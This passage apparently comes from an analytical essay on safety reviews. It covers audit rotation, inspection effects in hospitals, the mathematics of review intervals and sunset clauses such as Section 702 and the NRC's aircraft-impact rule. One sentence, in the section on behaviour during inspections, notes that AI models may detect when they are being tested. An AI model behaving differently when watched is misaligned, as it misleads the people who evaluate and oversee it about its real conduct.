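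The evidence on the drawbacks of rotation is also divided. One study found that audit partners did less planning and testing before handing over a client, the opposite of what supporters of rotation predict. But in South Africa, the heads of audit committees that had changed firms early told researchers that the fresh perspective was more useful than they had expected and the loss of knowledge less harmful.

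Audit studies are also an imperfect guide to safety reviews because most measure audit quality indirectly, for example through accounting adjustments that managers can use to make profits look better. They seldom show whether a new auditor found a specific error that the old one had missed. A nuclear plant or refinery may take longer to understand than a set of accounts, and qualified reviewers can be scarce, as they were for the Magnox stations.

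### How people behave during an inspection

Even a fresh, independent reviewer sees only what happens during the visit. Most US hospitals seek accreditation from the Joint Commission, a private body whose inspectors arrive unannounced, usually 18 to 36 months after the last visit. They stay for several days, watch staff at work and examine records.

Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, used these visits as a natural experiment. Patients do not know when inspectors will come, so those who arrive during an inspection should be about as ill as those who arrive shortly before or after. The study covered patients with Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. It compared 244,787 admissions in inspection weeks with 1,462,339 in the three weeks before and after.

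Of patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent in ordinary weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or roughly 290 fewer deaths among the patients admitted during inspections. The drop was larger at major teaching hospitals, from 6.41 to 5.93 per cent. The researchers also assigned false inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the real decrease was larger than 99.5 per cent of the resulting changes.

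The effect is small, and the confidence interval comes close to zero. The study also could not establish what staff did differently. The number of admissions, the length of stay, and the measures of infection and other complications did not change significantly. Hospitals can guess roughly when an inspection is due, so if some were already being more careful in the weeks before, the comparison would understate the effect.

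The improvement did not last beyond the visit, so the inspectors saw slightly better care than patients normally received. This problem mainly affects reviews of how people work, since a cracked pipe looks the same whether or not an inspector is present. It can also arise with AI models that detect when they are being tested. Reviewers of working practices can partly avoid the problem by using records from before the visit, as the Fawley team did with its alarm history.

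### Auditing as ritual

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made a broader criticism in *The Audit Society* (1997). From the early 1980s, auditing spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment, which Power attributes to political demands for accountability. The quality of such work is hard to observe directly, so auditors often check an organisation's own control systems instead. The organisation learns to produce records that auditors can check, and the audit becomes a ritual that reassures people without anyone examining the work itself.

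The Nimrod safety case fits this description well. It had a contractor, a customer, an independent adviser and a formal approval, but nobody resolved the hazards. The "programmatic" checks in some nuclear reviews are open to the same criticism.

In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power recalls critics objecting that he had not explained how such rituals sustain themselves. He answers in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* that keeping an audit trail shapes people's habits, so they continue to produce the kind of record it requires. But he also argues there that auditing does not inherently undermine the values it is supposed to protect.

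There is a strong case for keeping records, even ones that seem pointless at the time. Reviewers could have learned a great deal from Oroville's borehole logs, and from the wear readings that Alaska Airlines was not required to keep. A good record contains measurements and assumptions that later reviewers can test, not just the previous team's conclusion that the risk was acceptable.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

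Rotation is the most studied remedy, but the results from auditing don't justify replacing every reviewer at once. A team that mixes old and new reviewers, like the one the IAEA recommends for a global assessment, is a reasonable compromise.

Doing a full redo every second cycle has a good rationale but little direct evidence behind it. Kenny recommends it for refineries, and the US dam regulator adopted a similar pattern in 2021, but neither has yet shown that it finds more than repeated updates. The time required is easier to estimate. If an update takes a tenth as long as a full study, two updates take 0.2 times as long as one full study, an update and a redo take 1.1 times as long, and two redos take twice as long. Alternating therefore takes a little over half as long as doing a full redo every cycle.

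*Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers and colleagues, 2017), a randomised trial in Danish public hospitals, found no significant difference in how many failures to meet the standards the two kinds of visit detected. Barnett and colleagues did not compare the two, since all their inspections were unannounced. Surprise prevents staff from tidying up beforehand, but they can still change their behaviour once the inspectors arrive.

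The most direct check on inherited assumptions would be a second team that works without seeing the first team's conclusions. Suppose each team misses one hazard in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if reading the first report leads the second team to repeat half of its omissions, both will miss one in twenty. The process safety guidance reports no trial of this method, and even in a redo under the IChemE Safety Centre's guidance, the team checks new findings against the old report as it goes.

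A blind second review of an entire refinery would be expensive, but a company could try it on a few sections chosen at random. The second team would need the drawings, operating data and access to the plant, and would see the earlier conclusions only after recording its own. The company could then estimate how much its ordinary reviews were missing by counting the serious hazards that only the second team found.

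## How often to review

In its draft guide, the IAEA supports reviewing nuclear plants every ten years by listing ten developments that are likely within a decade, but it gives no calculation for the interval. The developments include new safety standards, lessons from major accidents elsewhere, and changes in nearby industry and population, as well as accumulated modifications, aging equipment, and changes in staff and management at the plant itself.

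The list gives good reason to expect that a review after ten years will have plenty to examine. It doesn't establish that ten years is soon enough, because it leaves out how much harm these changes could do before then, and it would support eight or twelve years almost as well. The draft warns more specifically that longer gaps could delay the discovery of important problems and that the organisation could lose the direct knowledge people gained in previous reviews. If a tenth of a review team leaves each year, only about a third of its members remain after ten years, and a fifth after fifteen.

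The ten-year timing of the first review is approximate. According to the IAEA's *DS535 RC members comments Resolution Table* (2025), China asked for wording that would have operators finish the first review about ten years after start-up. The agency kept the vaguer word "performed" because countries differ on when a review counts as finished. A review can take three years, so a plant that began its first one in year ten could be 13 years old before the results were complete.

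In Britain, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate treated ten years as the maximum interval between reviews. It or the operator could choose a shorter one if a form of ageing needed closer attention, if experience or new standards suggested an earlier review, or if the use of the plant changed significantly. After two rounds of Magnox reviews, the inspectorate concluded that some kinds of deterioration needed more frequent checks. The operators set up common arrangements for these checks, and inspectors considered the results before allowing a reactor to restart after its compulsory shutdown every two to three years.

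### Jefferson's 19 years

In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson calculated how long a law should last. He started from the principle that the earth belongs to the living, so one generation cannot bind the next. He reasoned that a majority of adults can bind a society only until most of the adults alive at the time have died.

Jefferson estimated how long it takes for half the adults alive at a given time to die. He used a table by the French naturalist Buffon that listed the ages at death of 23,994 people. If that many people were born every year and died at those ages, the society would always contain 617,703 people, of whom 348,417 would be over 21. Half of these adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded to 19 years. He concluded that every constitution, law and public debt should expire after that time. He thought the power to repeal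 a law was no substitute, because factions, bribery and unequal representation could keep a majority from using it.

Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, with objections to making constitutions, debts and ordinary laws expire. A constitution that expired regularly would lose the respect that comes with age, encourage factions, and risk leaving the country without a government. Debts could pay for things that benefit later generations, such as defence against conquest, and might take more than 19 years to repay. If ordinary laws lapsed, so would most property rights, and property would lose value as the expiry date approached. Madison thought it more practical to assume that people consent to the laws they don't reject, but he still saw Jefferson's principle as a useful restraint in particular cases.

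Most of these objections concern expiry, so a review during which the law stays in force would avoid them. The point about property values also applies to reviews, since a review that puts a permission in doubt does harm before it begins. Jefferson's method is also limited as a guide to safety reviews because it measures how fast the people who agreed to a law die, which may have little to do with how fast the law stops working.

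### How long a problem stays hidden

*Inspection Policies*, a textbook chapter on maintenance, covers equipment whose failures go unnoticed until someone checks, such as a hospital's standby generator. If checks come every T years and a failure is equally likely at any time between two checks, it goes undetected for T/2 years on average.

That assumes every check finds the problem. Suppose instead that each review finds it with probability p, independently of earlier reviews. The average wait for the first review is still T/2. On average it takes 1/p reviews to find the problem, so there are 1/p − 1 further intervals to wait. The mean delay is therefore

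T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2).

| Chance that one review finds the problem | Mean delay, reviews every 10 years | Mean delay, reviews every 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| 90% | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 50% | 15 years | 7.5 years |
| 25% | 35 years | 17.5 years |

Reviews that miss many problems leave them in place much longer. If a review is held every ten years and finds half of the existing problems each time, the average problem lasts 15 years, compared with five under a perfect review. To cut the average to five years without improving the reviews, the organisation would have to hold one every three years and four months.

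### The cheapest interval

Frequent reviews cost more, and rare ones let more harm accumulate. Let a review cost C, and let the yearly harm from uncorrected drift grow by a each year. After t years the harm is running at at per year, so over a whole interval it adds up to aT²/2. Dividing the cost of the review and the harm by the length of the interval gives an average yearly cost of

C/T + aT/2.

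A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at T = √(2C/a).

Suppose a review costs £5 million and drift does harm at a rate of £100,000 a year after one year, £200,000 after two, and so on. The cheapest interval is √(10,000,000/100,000), or ten years. If drift is four times as fast, the cheapest interval is five years.

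| Interval | Reviews, £m a year | Harm, £m a year | Total | Total if drift is four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 10 years | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 20 years | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 4.25 |

Because of the square root, the ideal interval changes proportionally less than the speed of drift. An interval twice or half the ideal length raises the total by only a quarter, so rough estimates are good enough when drift is slow and familiar. But if drift is a hundred times as fast, an ideal interval of ten years falls to one. An interval that suits steel may therefore be far too long for software, which makes it hard to set the validity period of an AI certificate.

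*Inspection Policies* derives a formula of the same shape for failures that arrive at random, and notes that businesses use it to decide how often to reorder stock. For equipment that becomes more likely to fail with age, the chapter finds that the number of checks per year should rise with the square root of the failure rate. In one example, the equipment lasts about 443 time units on average. The best first check comes at 206 units, the second 102 units later and the third 85 after that. By the fourteenth check, the gap is down to 47. Regulators who review a plant every ten years throughout its life are therefore probably checking too often at the beginning or too seldom at the end. The calculation requires a known failure rate, although *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* also gives a schedule designed for the worst case when the rate is unknown.

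Assuming that harm grows steadily is convenient and sometimes reasonable. *Coating Breakdown Prediction for Ships and Inspection Planning* (2026) similarly uses the age of a defect in a ship's coating as a stand-in for its severity, which the data do not record. But drift may do no harm until a margin runs out, as with the hospital generator in a power cut.

### The time between a defect and a failure

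Maintenance researchers deal with this kind of threshold by dividing a machine's life into two stages. The first lasts until an inspection could reveal a defect, and the second lasts from then until the machine fails. The length of the second stage is called the "delay time", a concept that dates from work on building maintenance in 1976. An inspection can prevent the failure only if it happens during the delay time and somebody recognises the defect.

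If a defect takes six years to cause a failure, a review held every ten years has a 60 per cent chance of falling within that period. If reviewers spot only half of such defects, these reviews would prevent 30 per cent of the failures. Reviews every five years would prevent 55 per cent, because at least one, and occasionally two, would take place before the failure.

The delay time also depends on who inspects and how. Wang's *Delay Time Modelling* gives the example of a car whose exhaust falls off because a bracket has rusted through. The driver has almost no warning, but a mechanic looking underneath might have seen the rust weeks or months earlier. A deeper inspection thus gives the organisation more time to prevent the failure, so it can inspect less often for the same protection.

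Wang also describes a study of infusion pumps in the intensive-care, neurosurgery and heart units of an English teaching hospital. The researchers used the repair histories of 105 pumps of one type and 35 of another to estimate how defects developed. With an inspection cost of £15 and failure costs of £2,000 and £1,000, the cheapest inspection intervals were about 30 days for the first type and 70 for the second. The hospital was checking both every six months. The recommended intervals depended heavily on the failure costs, which staff found extremely hard to estimate because a pump might fail when a patient needed it.

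Reviewers elsewhere could borrow one of the methods for collecting this kind of data. In a 1984 study, technicians who repaired a failure estimated how long ago an inspection could first have revealed the defect. If an inspection had caught the defect before it caused a failure, they also estimated how much longer the repair could have waited. The estimates are rough, but a review team could make them for every deviation it finds. If a problem had been visible at the last two reviews, the organisation would know both had missed it.

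### Problems that repetition will not find

Wang reports that no case study supported the assumption that inspections find every defect. The usual correction is to give each inspection a fixed probability of finding a defect, as in the delay formula above, but this can make frequent, superficial reviews look like excellent value. If drift grows steadily, a review that always finds it is worth up to three times the price of one that finds it half the time. In process safety, an update takes about a tenth as long as a full study, so on these assumptions a company should choose the update and repeat it often.

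The calculation treats each review as a fresh chance, like another toss of a coin. But reviewers who use the same method tend to miss the same things, as they did at Oroville for decades. Let b be the share of problems that the method cannot reveal, and p the chance that one review finds any of the others. After n reviews, the share found is

(1 − b)(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ).

The table assumes that p is 50 per cent.

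| Number of reviews | Found if the method can reveal everything | Found if it cannot reveal 30% | Found if it cannot reveal 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 35% | 43% |
| 2 | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| 3 | 88% | 61% | 74% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | just under 70% | 85% |

Reviewing more often cannot replace reviewing in more depth. If a method has a blind spot of 30 per cent, three reviews find 61 per cent of the problems, and any number of reviews using the same method can find at most 70 per cent. A better method that halves the blind spot finds more than that in three reviews. Problems in the blind spot stay hidden until something fails or somebody looks in a different way, so there is no limit on the average delay in finding them.

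The organisation may not be able to tell from its own records that its review method misses some kinds of problem. Of 100 problems, the first review would find 35, the second about 18 and the third about 9. Managers would see the findings halve each time and might reasonably conclude that the plant was nearly free of problems, when 39 remained, 30 of which the method could not detect. Only a different method could reveal those 30. The falling number of findings at Fawley is inconclusive for the same reason.

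### When reviewers seldom find anything

When reviews are more frequent, each has fewer new problems to find, and reviewers may be more likely to miss them. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this effect of rarity in a hospital's breast cancer screening service. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into 14 radiologists' normal work, so that about 1 per cent of the cases they read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent.

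The radiologists knew that the second session was an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets were rare, possibly because its task was fairly easy. Reading a mammogram is also very different from reviewing a power station for two years. Still, the hospital figures give a rough idea of how much rarity could matter. If halving the interval from ten years to five also cut the chance of detection from 88 to 70 per cent, the mean delay would fall from 6.4 years to 4.6. It would have fallen to 3.2 if detection had stayed at 88 per cent, so the more frequent reviews would still help but would lose almost half of their expected benefit.

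Workload can have a similar effect. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, a study of thousands of food safety inspections, Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel found that inspectors cited more violations if the last place they visited had been worse. Citations also fell with each further inspection in a day, by 3.2 per cent according to The Counter. An organisation that doubles the number of reviews without hiring more reviewers may therefore get less from each.

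One remedy is to plant known problems for reviewers to find. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters on a screen. Adding trials that always contained a target made the students better at finding the real targets, but mostly when these resembled the planted ones. Planted errors in a safety file might keep reviewers alert to familiar kinds of mistake, but would do little to help them find kinds that nobody had thought to plant.

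### Adding event triggers to the calendar

Reviews on fixed dates waste effort if nothing has changed and come late if something changes suddenly. Control engineers have compared fixed schedules with event triggers mathematically. *On Event-Based Sampling for LQG-Optimal Control* (Thelander Andrén, Bernhardsson and colleagues, 2017) considers quantities that wander at random and that a controller corrects at each check. For a single quantity, checking at regular times led to three times the average squared deviation of checking only when the deviation reached a limit, with the same average number of checks.

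The advantage of event triggers shrinks when there are more quantities to control. With n quantities that vary equally and matter equally, the ratio is 1 + 2/n. The ratio is only about 1.14 for 14 quantities, the number of safety factors in a nuclear review. Much of the drift in the earlier examples was steadier than a random walk. If a margin shrinks by the same amount every year, it reaches any limit at regular intervals, and an event trigger has no advantage over a well-chosen fixed schedule.

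The comparison also assumes that sensors monitor every quantity continuously and that the only expense is acting on the measurements. In a dam or a hospital, monitoring is often the expensive part. *Innovation-Based Sampling for New Information* (2026) observes that, under its version of an event trigger, the absence of a new sample is informative because it means the system has not entered an unfamiliar state. An organisation can draw that conclusion only if its alarms work and their limits still make sense. A scheduled review is a good time to check both.

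It makes sense to let events bring a full review forward, but not delay it past its calendar date. An inquiry into one incident should not reset the review date for everything else. Suppose a plant had its last full review in 2020 and the next is due in 2030. In 2028 a pump fails, and the owner investigates the pumps thoroughly. If the regulator accepted that as the ten-yearly review and set the next one for 2038, the rest of the plant would go 18 years without a full review.

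## What happens if nobody acts: sunset clauses

Scheduling a review does not guarantee that anyone will carry it out or reach a decision afterwards. If a dam's consultants report late or a refinery's managers postpone a hazard study, the dam or refinery usually keeps operating. A sunset clause changes this default, so that a law or permission expires unless someone renews it.

### How an expiry date shifts the burden

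Suppose a legislature has 100 members and needs 51 votes to pass a bill. Forty members support a certain law, 35 oppose it, and the other 25 don't care enough to vote. If the law is permanent, it stays, because its opponents can't get 51 votes to repeal it. But if it has a sunset clause, the same opinions lead to its expiry, because its supporters can't get 51 votes to renew it.

A veto widens the difference between permanent laws and laws that expire. To repeal a permanent US law that the president wants to keep, opponents need two-thirds of both chambers of Congress. If the law has an expiry date, a majority in one chamber can end it by declining to renew it. An expiry date therefore helps those who are content to let the law lapse, whether or not they have the better argument.

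Jefferson wanted all laws to expire by default. In *The End of Liberalism* (1969), the political scientist Theodore Lowi proposed a limit of five to ten years on the laws that create government agencies. Lowi thought agencies with vague mandates ended up bargaining with the interest groups they were supposed to regulate. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and within a few years about 35 states had one.

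By the 1990s, several states had repealed their sunset laws or replaced them with performance audits that carried no threat of termination, the economist Ryan Quandt writes in a summary for the Archbridge Institute. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, count three states that never had a sunset law and five that repealed theirs. Some of the surviving laws cover every agency the legislature has created, others cover only the boards that license occupations, and in some states legislators choose what to review.

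### The Texas procedure

Texas adopted its sunset law in 1977 and has one of the most active programmes. Most agencies come up for review every 12 years. The legislature holds its regular sessions in odd-numbered years, so the process for an agency due in 2027 begins in 2025.

The agency must submit a self-evaluation of its functions, results and any problems it sees by September 2025. The permanent staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission then examine the agency and publish their recommendations. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, holds a hearing and votes on what to propose. In early 2027 the legislature receives a bill to continue the agency, usually with changes. If the bill passes, the agency normally gets another 12 years. If no such bill passes, the law abolishes the agency on 1 September 2027 and allows it up to a year to wind up its business.

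In Texas, reviewers carry out the main examination of an agency, whereas a nuclear operator carries out its own. The standard also differs, because the Texas reviewers ask whether the state still needs the agency. An agency can therefore fail even if it has done exactly what its founding law required.

In 2025, the legislature ended the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass the bill that would have continued it. According to the Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, reviewers had found that the lottery's commissioners often played a passive role in critical functions and had no clear vision for the agency. A separate law moved the lottery and charitable bingo to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, so people could still buy tickets, and ordered a limited review of the lottery in 2028–29.

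### What the reviews ended and what they found

Sunset reviews seldom abolish anything important. Between 1976 and 1989, states ended about 13 per cent of the agencies they reviewed. Later counts depend heavily on which bodies they include.

| Reviews counted | Number | Bodies or laws ended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven states, 2005–2014 | 505 | 104 | 21% |
| The same states without Ohio | 231 | 25 | 11% |
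| Texas since 1977, abolished outright | 603 | 42 | 7% |
| Texas since 1977, including mergers and transfers | 603 | 96 | 16% |

The first two rows come from Baugus and Bose, who exclude Ohio because it reviews an unusual number of small boards and temporary committees. An "ended" body may also continue under another name. Maryland, for example, abolished its State Board of Electrologists, which regulated permanent hair removal, and gave the work to a committee of its nursing board.

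Termination rates are a poor measure of whether a review was useful, because most of the changes happen at agencies that survive. In an informal sample of 15 reviews, Baugus and Bose found seven renewals with significant changes, five without, two abolitions and one postponed decision. The Texas commission reports that about 80 per cent of its recommendations to the legislature have become law since 2001.

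Baugus and Bose started with a cynical explanation for sunset laws. They expected legislators to threaten licensing boards to attract donations and favours from the professions concerned. They looked for signs of this in the committees that handle sunset reviews, such as extra seats for the majority party or places for its leaders. Of the 25 states with enough information, five had committees that were more partisan than the legislature and four involved the leadership, but only one did both. This is weak evidence against the theory, since they had no data on donations.

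Baugus and Bose concluded that sunset clauses mainly give legislators bargaining power over the executive. Once a legislature has created an agency, the governor influences it from day to day, and its policies drift away from what the legislators wanted. Most state legislators work part-time and find this drift hard to follow. They could cut the agency's money, but the agency is often part of a large department whose whole budget they would not seriously threaten. An expiry date lets them threaten one agency at a time. Occasional terminations make the threat believable. In one example they give, the Texas board that licensed dentists lapsed after it failed to reach a compromise that the legislature wanted.

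If this account is right, a sunset review can correct drift without much investigation, because an agency that fears abolition has a reason to ask what legislators want. But it corrects only drift away from the legislature's wishes. A dental board could satisfy every legislator while its inspections of dental surgeries slowly became less thorough.

Some Texas reviews did find cumulative change. In 2018–19, reviewers reported that the state was still regulating alcohol under laws largely unchanged since 1935, and the legislature then cut the number of licence and permit types from 75 to 36. The 2020–21 review of the Department of Licensing and Regulation found a problem more like that of the hospital generator. The legislature had been sending new or troubled programmes to the department for decades, and reviewers found that these additions had left it with little room for more. The legislature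 abolished 29 licences to reduce the department's workload, but four years later made it responsible for the lottery as well.

These examples come from the commission's own list of achievements, which does not mention reviews that missed problems. They also don't show that the problems had gone unnoticed before the reviews. Anyone who applied for a Texas liquor licence would have known that the rules were complicated. The review was useful because it forced the legislature to deal with a known problem.

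### Claims about savings and growth

The Texas commission says its reviews have saved or raised $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar the state spent on them. An earlier study from Nevada, which Baugus and Bose cite, put the Texas return at $27 per dollar. Both figures rely on estimates of what would have happened without the reviews, and legislators might have made some of the changes anyway.

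Jonathan Waller tested for a broader effect in a 2009 dissertation at Clemson University. States with sunset laws spent slightly less than states without them, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The two results are compatible, because savings of $1.1 billion over 40 years come to about $27 million a year, which would be too little to notice in the budget of a state as large as Texas.

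*An iridescent sunset* (2025), by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt, makes a far stronger claim. Jones and Quandt used data on US states from 1963 to 2022 to compare economic changes in states after they adopted sunset laws with changes in other states over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. Adoption was associated with an average rise of about 27 per cent in real economic output per person within ten years, or roughly $9,000, according to Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* gives a range of 27 to 60 per cent.

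The study also covered clauses that make individual regulations expire. Tennessee's rules lapse within about a year unless the legislature renews them. Jones and Quandt compared Tennessee with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before it adopted this system in 1991, and found a gain of about $3,000 per person. Results for New Hampshire and Utah were positive but inconclusive, and Idaho's system was too new to judge.

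The 27 per cent figure is hard to believe as an effect of sunset laws. It amounts to an extra 2.4 percentage points of growth a year for a decade. US output per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year over the long run, so for the figure to be right, reviews that abolish a tenth of licensing boards and save Texas about a dollar per resident per year would have to more than double the growth rate. Repealing bad regulations could help the economy in ways that don't appear in a state budget, but probably not on that scale.

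Most states adopted their laws within a few years, so few good comparisons were left by the early 1980s. Oil prices and migration were also changing state economies at the time. Quandt acknowledges that the average effect became meaningfully smaller after the researchers dropped poorly matched states, and that some groups of states had smaller or negative results. Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which promotes sunset laws, so an independent replication would be useful. The public data and code should make that easier.

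Even a sound estimate would not answer the question about drift, because Waller measured spending, Jones and Quandt measured economic output, and Baugus and Bose counted terminations. To study drift, researchers would sample agencies and check whether reviewers found problems that auditors, courts and complaints had missed.

### Section 702, a power that Congress kept renewing

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. The agencies collect from hundreds of thousands of people a year, and the government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the results, according to Michigan Public (2026). The agencies also collect messages from Americans in contact with these foreigners. Much of the argument over renewal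 concerns when officials may search the data for information about Americans.

Congress renewed the law in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The earlier renewals had lasted more than five years, but House Speaker Mike Johnson shortened the last one (Marquis, *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*, 2025). The 2024 renewal also made 56 changes to the programme, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026). The expiry date gave critics an opportunity to demand changes in return for their votes, but it did not reveal the FBI's improper searches, which judges and Justice Department auditors had already documented.

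The next renewal was due in April 2026. Congress first extended the deadline by 10 days. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Congress added another 45 days on 30 April, after the Senate declined to take up a three-year renewal that the House had passed the day before. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) describes how the House failed to pass a third extension on 11 June. Members then left for a recess.

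The law lapsed at the end of the next day, for the first time since 2008. Negotiations had collapsed because of President Trump's appointment of a senior housing official, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026). A deadline can force legislators to negotiate, but it can't ensure that they discuss how well a programme works.

The surveillance did not stop. A special court approves the programme each year and had done so in March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* explains that agencies may keep operating under such an approval for up to a year after the court issues it, even without the statute. After that, they would have to use an older part of the act, which generally requires a court order for each target.

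Congress had still not renewed Section 702 by 18 July, according to ModernAction's *Congress has not renewed a major surveillance law after Section 702 lapsed* (2026). Unless it does, the practical deadline is March 2027, when the court's approval runs out. The campaign group EPIC argued in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) that this meant legislators did not need to rush through an extension without reforms. The extra months protect intelligence work if Congress lets the law lapse by accident, but they also reduce the pressure on Congress to decide.

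### The nuclear regulator's Sunset Rule

In April 2025, President Trump ordered several energy agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to put expiry dates on their regulations. The order exempted permitting systems that Congress had authorised and rules that an agency needs to fulfil its legal duties. The NRC (2025) concluded that these exemptions protected the vast majority of its rules, but in December it proposed expiry dates for a group of provisions it considered unused, outdated or duplicated.

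Most of the choices were easy to defend. One set of procedures for judging reactor sites early had last been used in the 1970s, nobody had ever used the agency's fast-track hearings, and several record-keeping rules repeated a requirement found elsewhere. An expiry date works well for removing such provisions, because a mistake would do little harm and anyone who needed a provision could ask the agency to keep it.

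The list also included a safety rule that the NRC adopted in response to the attacks of September 2001. Since 2009, companies applying to build a reactor have had to assess what would happen if a large commercial aircraft struck it. They must show that limited action by the operators would be enough to keep the core cool or the containment intact, and to keep the spent fuel safe.

The agency had used a quick procedure meant for uncontroversial changes, under which a serious objection stops the change. Six submissions raised such objections to the aircraft clause. Three came from private citizens, two from state agencies in Nevada and New York, and one from a policy institute. In January 2026 the NRC withdrew that clause and let the others take effect, as it announced in its notice *The Sunset Rule* (2026).

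Three months later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the clause back. *The Sunset Rule* (2026), issued on 8 April, ends the aircraft requirement on 8 April 2027 unless the agency extends it, for up to five years at a time. Before any extension, the agency must invite comments on the costs and benefits. The other provisions in the group expire earlier, on 8 January 2027. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated on 1 September, lists no extension of either date.

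The agency's main argument is that it never considered the aircraft rule necessary for adequate protection, only an improvement beyond that level. Other rules still require applicants to consider aircraft accidents when choosing a site, and operators to plan for large fires and explosions. Airports and cockpits are also more secure than in 2001. In Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026), an NRC official said that the improvement in safety no longer outweighs the cost.

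Critics replied that planning how to respond to a fire is not the same as designing a reactor to survive the impact. The NRC partly agreed. The aircraft rule is meant to reduce damage through the reactor's design, while the other rule relies more on what staff do afterwards.

The argument about cost also has two sides. In 2009, the NRC assumed that applicants would build large reactors with thick containment buildings, which already gave good protection, so the main expense was the assessment. Many companies now want to build smaller or more advanced reactors that may not have such buildings. The NRC points out that protecting these from an aircraft could cost much more. But the assessment is also more useful for a reactor with a weaker building. The agency expects safer designs and smaller sites to make up for at least part of the difference, and it has not yet published figures for either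 side.

The NRC has promised a full cost-benefit analysis before it removes the rule. However, that promise appears in the agency's explanation, while under the regulation itself the rule expires on a fixed date unless the NRC decides otherwise. Read literally, the regulation would end the requirement even if the analysis were late. An agency that wants to repeal a rule ordinarily has to propose the repeal, consider objections and give its reasons. Here, those who want to keep the rule need the agency to act in time.

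The rule's lapse could also affect existing plants. The NRC agreed with one commenter that certain operators could then alter features they had designed to withstand an aircraft impact. They would use the general procedure for modifications, so minimal increases in risk could add up here too.

The NRC has also provided for expiry dates in some future regulations. If one of these regulations fell under the backfit rule, NRC staff would have to justify it when they introduced it and again every few years to keep it.

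### Should the permission or the protection lapse?

Section 702 gives the government permission to act, while the aircraft rule requires a protection. Suppose a city licenses a warehouse to store chemicals and separately requires all such warehouses to have sprinklers. Both expire in June, and the council is too busy to renew either. If the licence lapses, the warehouse has to close until the council renews it, but if the sprinkler rule lapses, the owner can stop maintaining the sprinklers and carry on.

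The better default depends on which mistake would do more harm. Let p be the chance that an arrangement still deserves to continue, L the loss if a good one ends, and H the harm if a bad one continues. If nobody acts, expiry costs pL on average and continuation costs (1 − p)H. Expiry is the better default when

(1 − p)H > pL.

Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the warehouse is still safe enough for its licence, and the same chance that the sprinkler rule is still needed. Closing the warehouse needlessly or keeping a needless sprinkler rule would each cost £1 million, and an unsafe warehouse would cost £20 million.

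| What expires | Average cost of expiry if nobody acts | Average cost of continuation if nobody acts | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The licence | 0.9 × £1m = £0.9m | 0.1 × £20m = £2m | Expiry |
| The sprinkler rule | 0.9 × £20m = £18m | 0.1 × £1m = £0.1m | Continuation |

The likelihood that nobody acts affects how much is at stake but not the choice itself, since it multiplies both harms equally. If a useful safeguard comes up for renewal every five years and has a 5 per cent chance of lapsing by accident each time, its chance of surviving six renewals is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. After 30 years, there is roughly a one in four chance that it has lapsed, even if nobody ever decided against it.

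Putting the expiry date on the permission also makes practical sense, because the warehouse owner will lose money if the licence lapses and will therefore remind the council, supply the documents and press for a decision. People who live nearby have less money and may not know that the sprinkler rule is about to end. The same imbalance affected the aircraft rule, which drew only six serious objections in a country with 94 operating reactors.

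It isn't always obvious whether a law is a permission or a protection. Supporters of Section 702 see surveillance as a protection against attacks, while critics see it as a permission to intrude on people's privacy. Supporters of the US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, which lapsed in 2004, saw it as a protection, while opponents saw it as a restriction on liberty. Calling a law a permission doesn't settle such a dispute, but comparing harms at least makes both sides estimate the ones they fear. A single law may also contain both permissions and protections. For instance, a sunset clause that ends a public body's permission to use an AI system should not also end people's right to appeal against past decisions.

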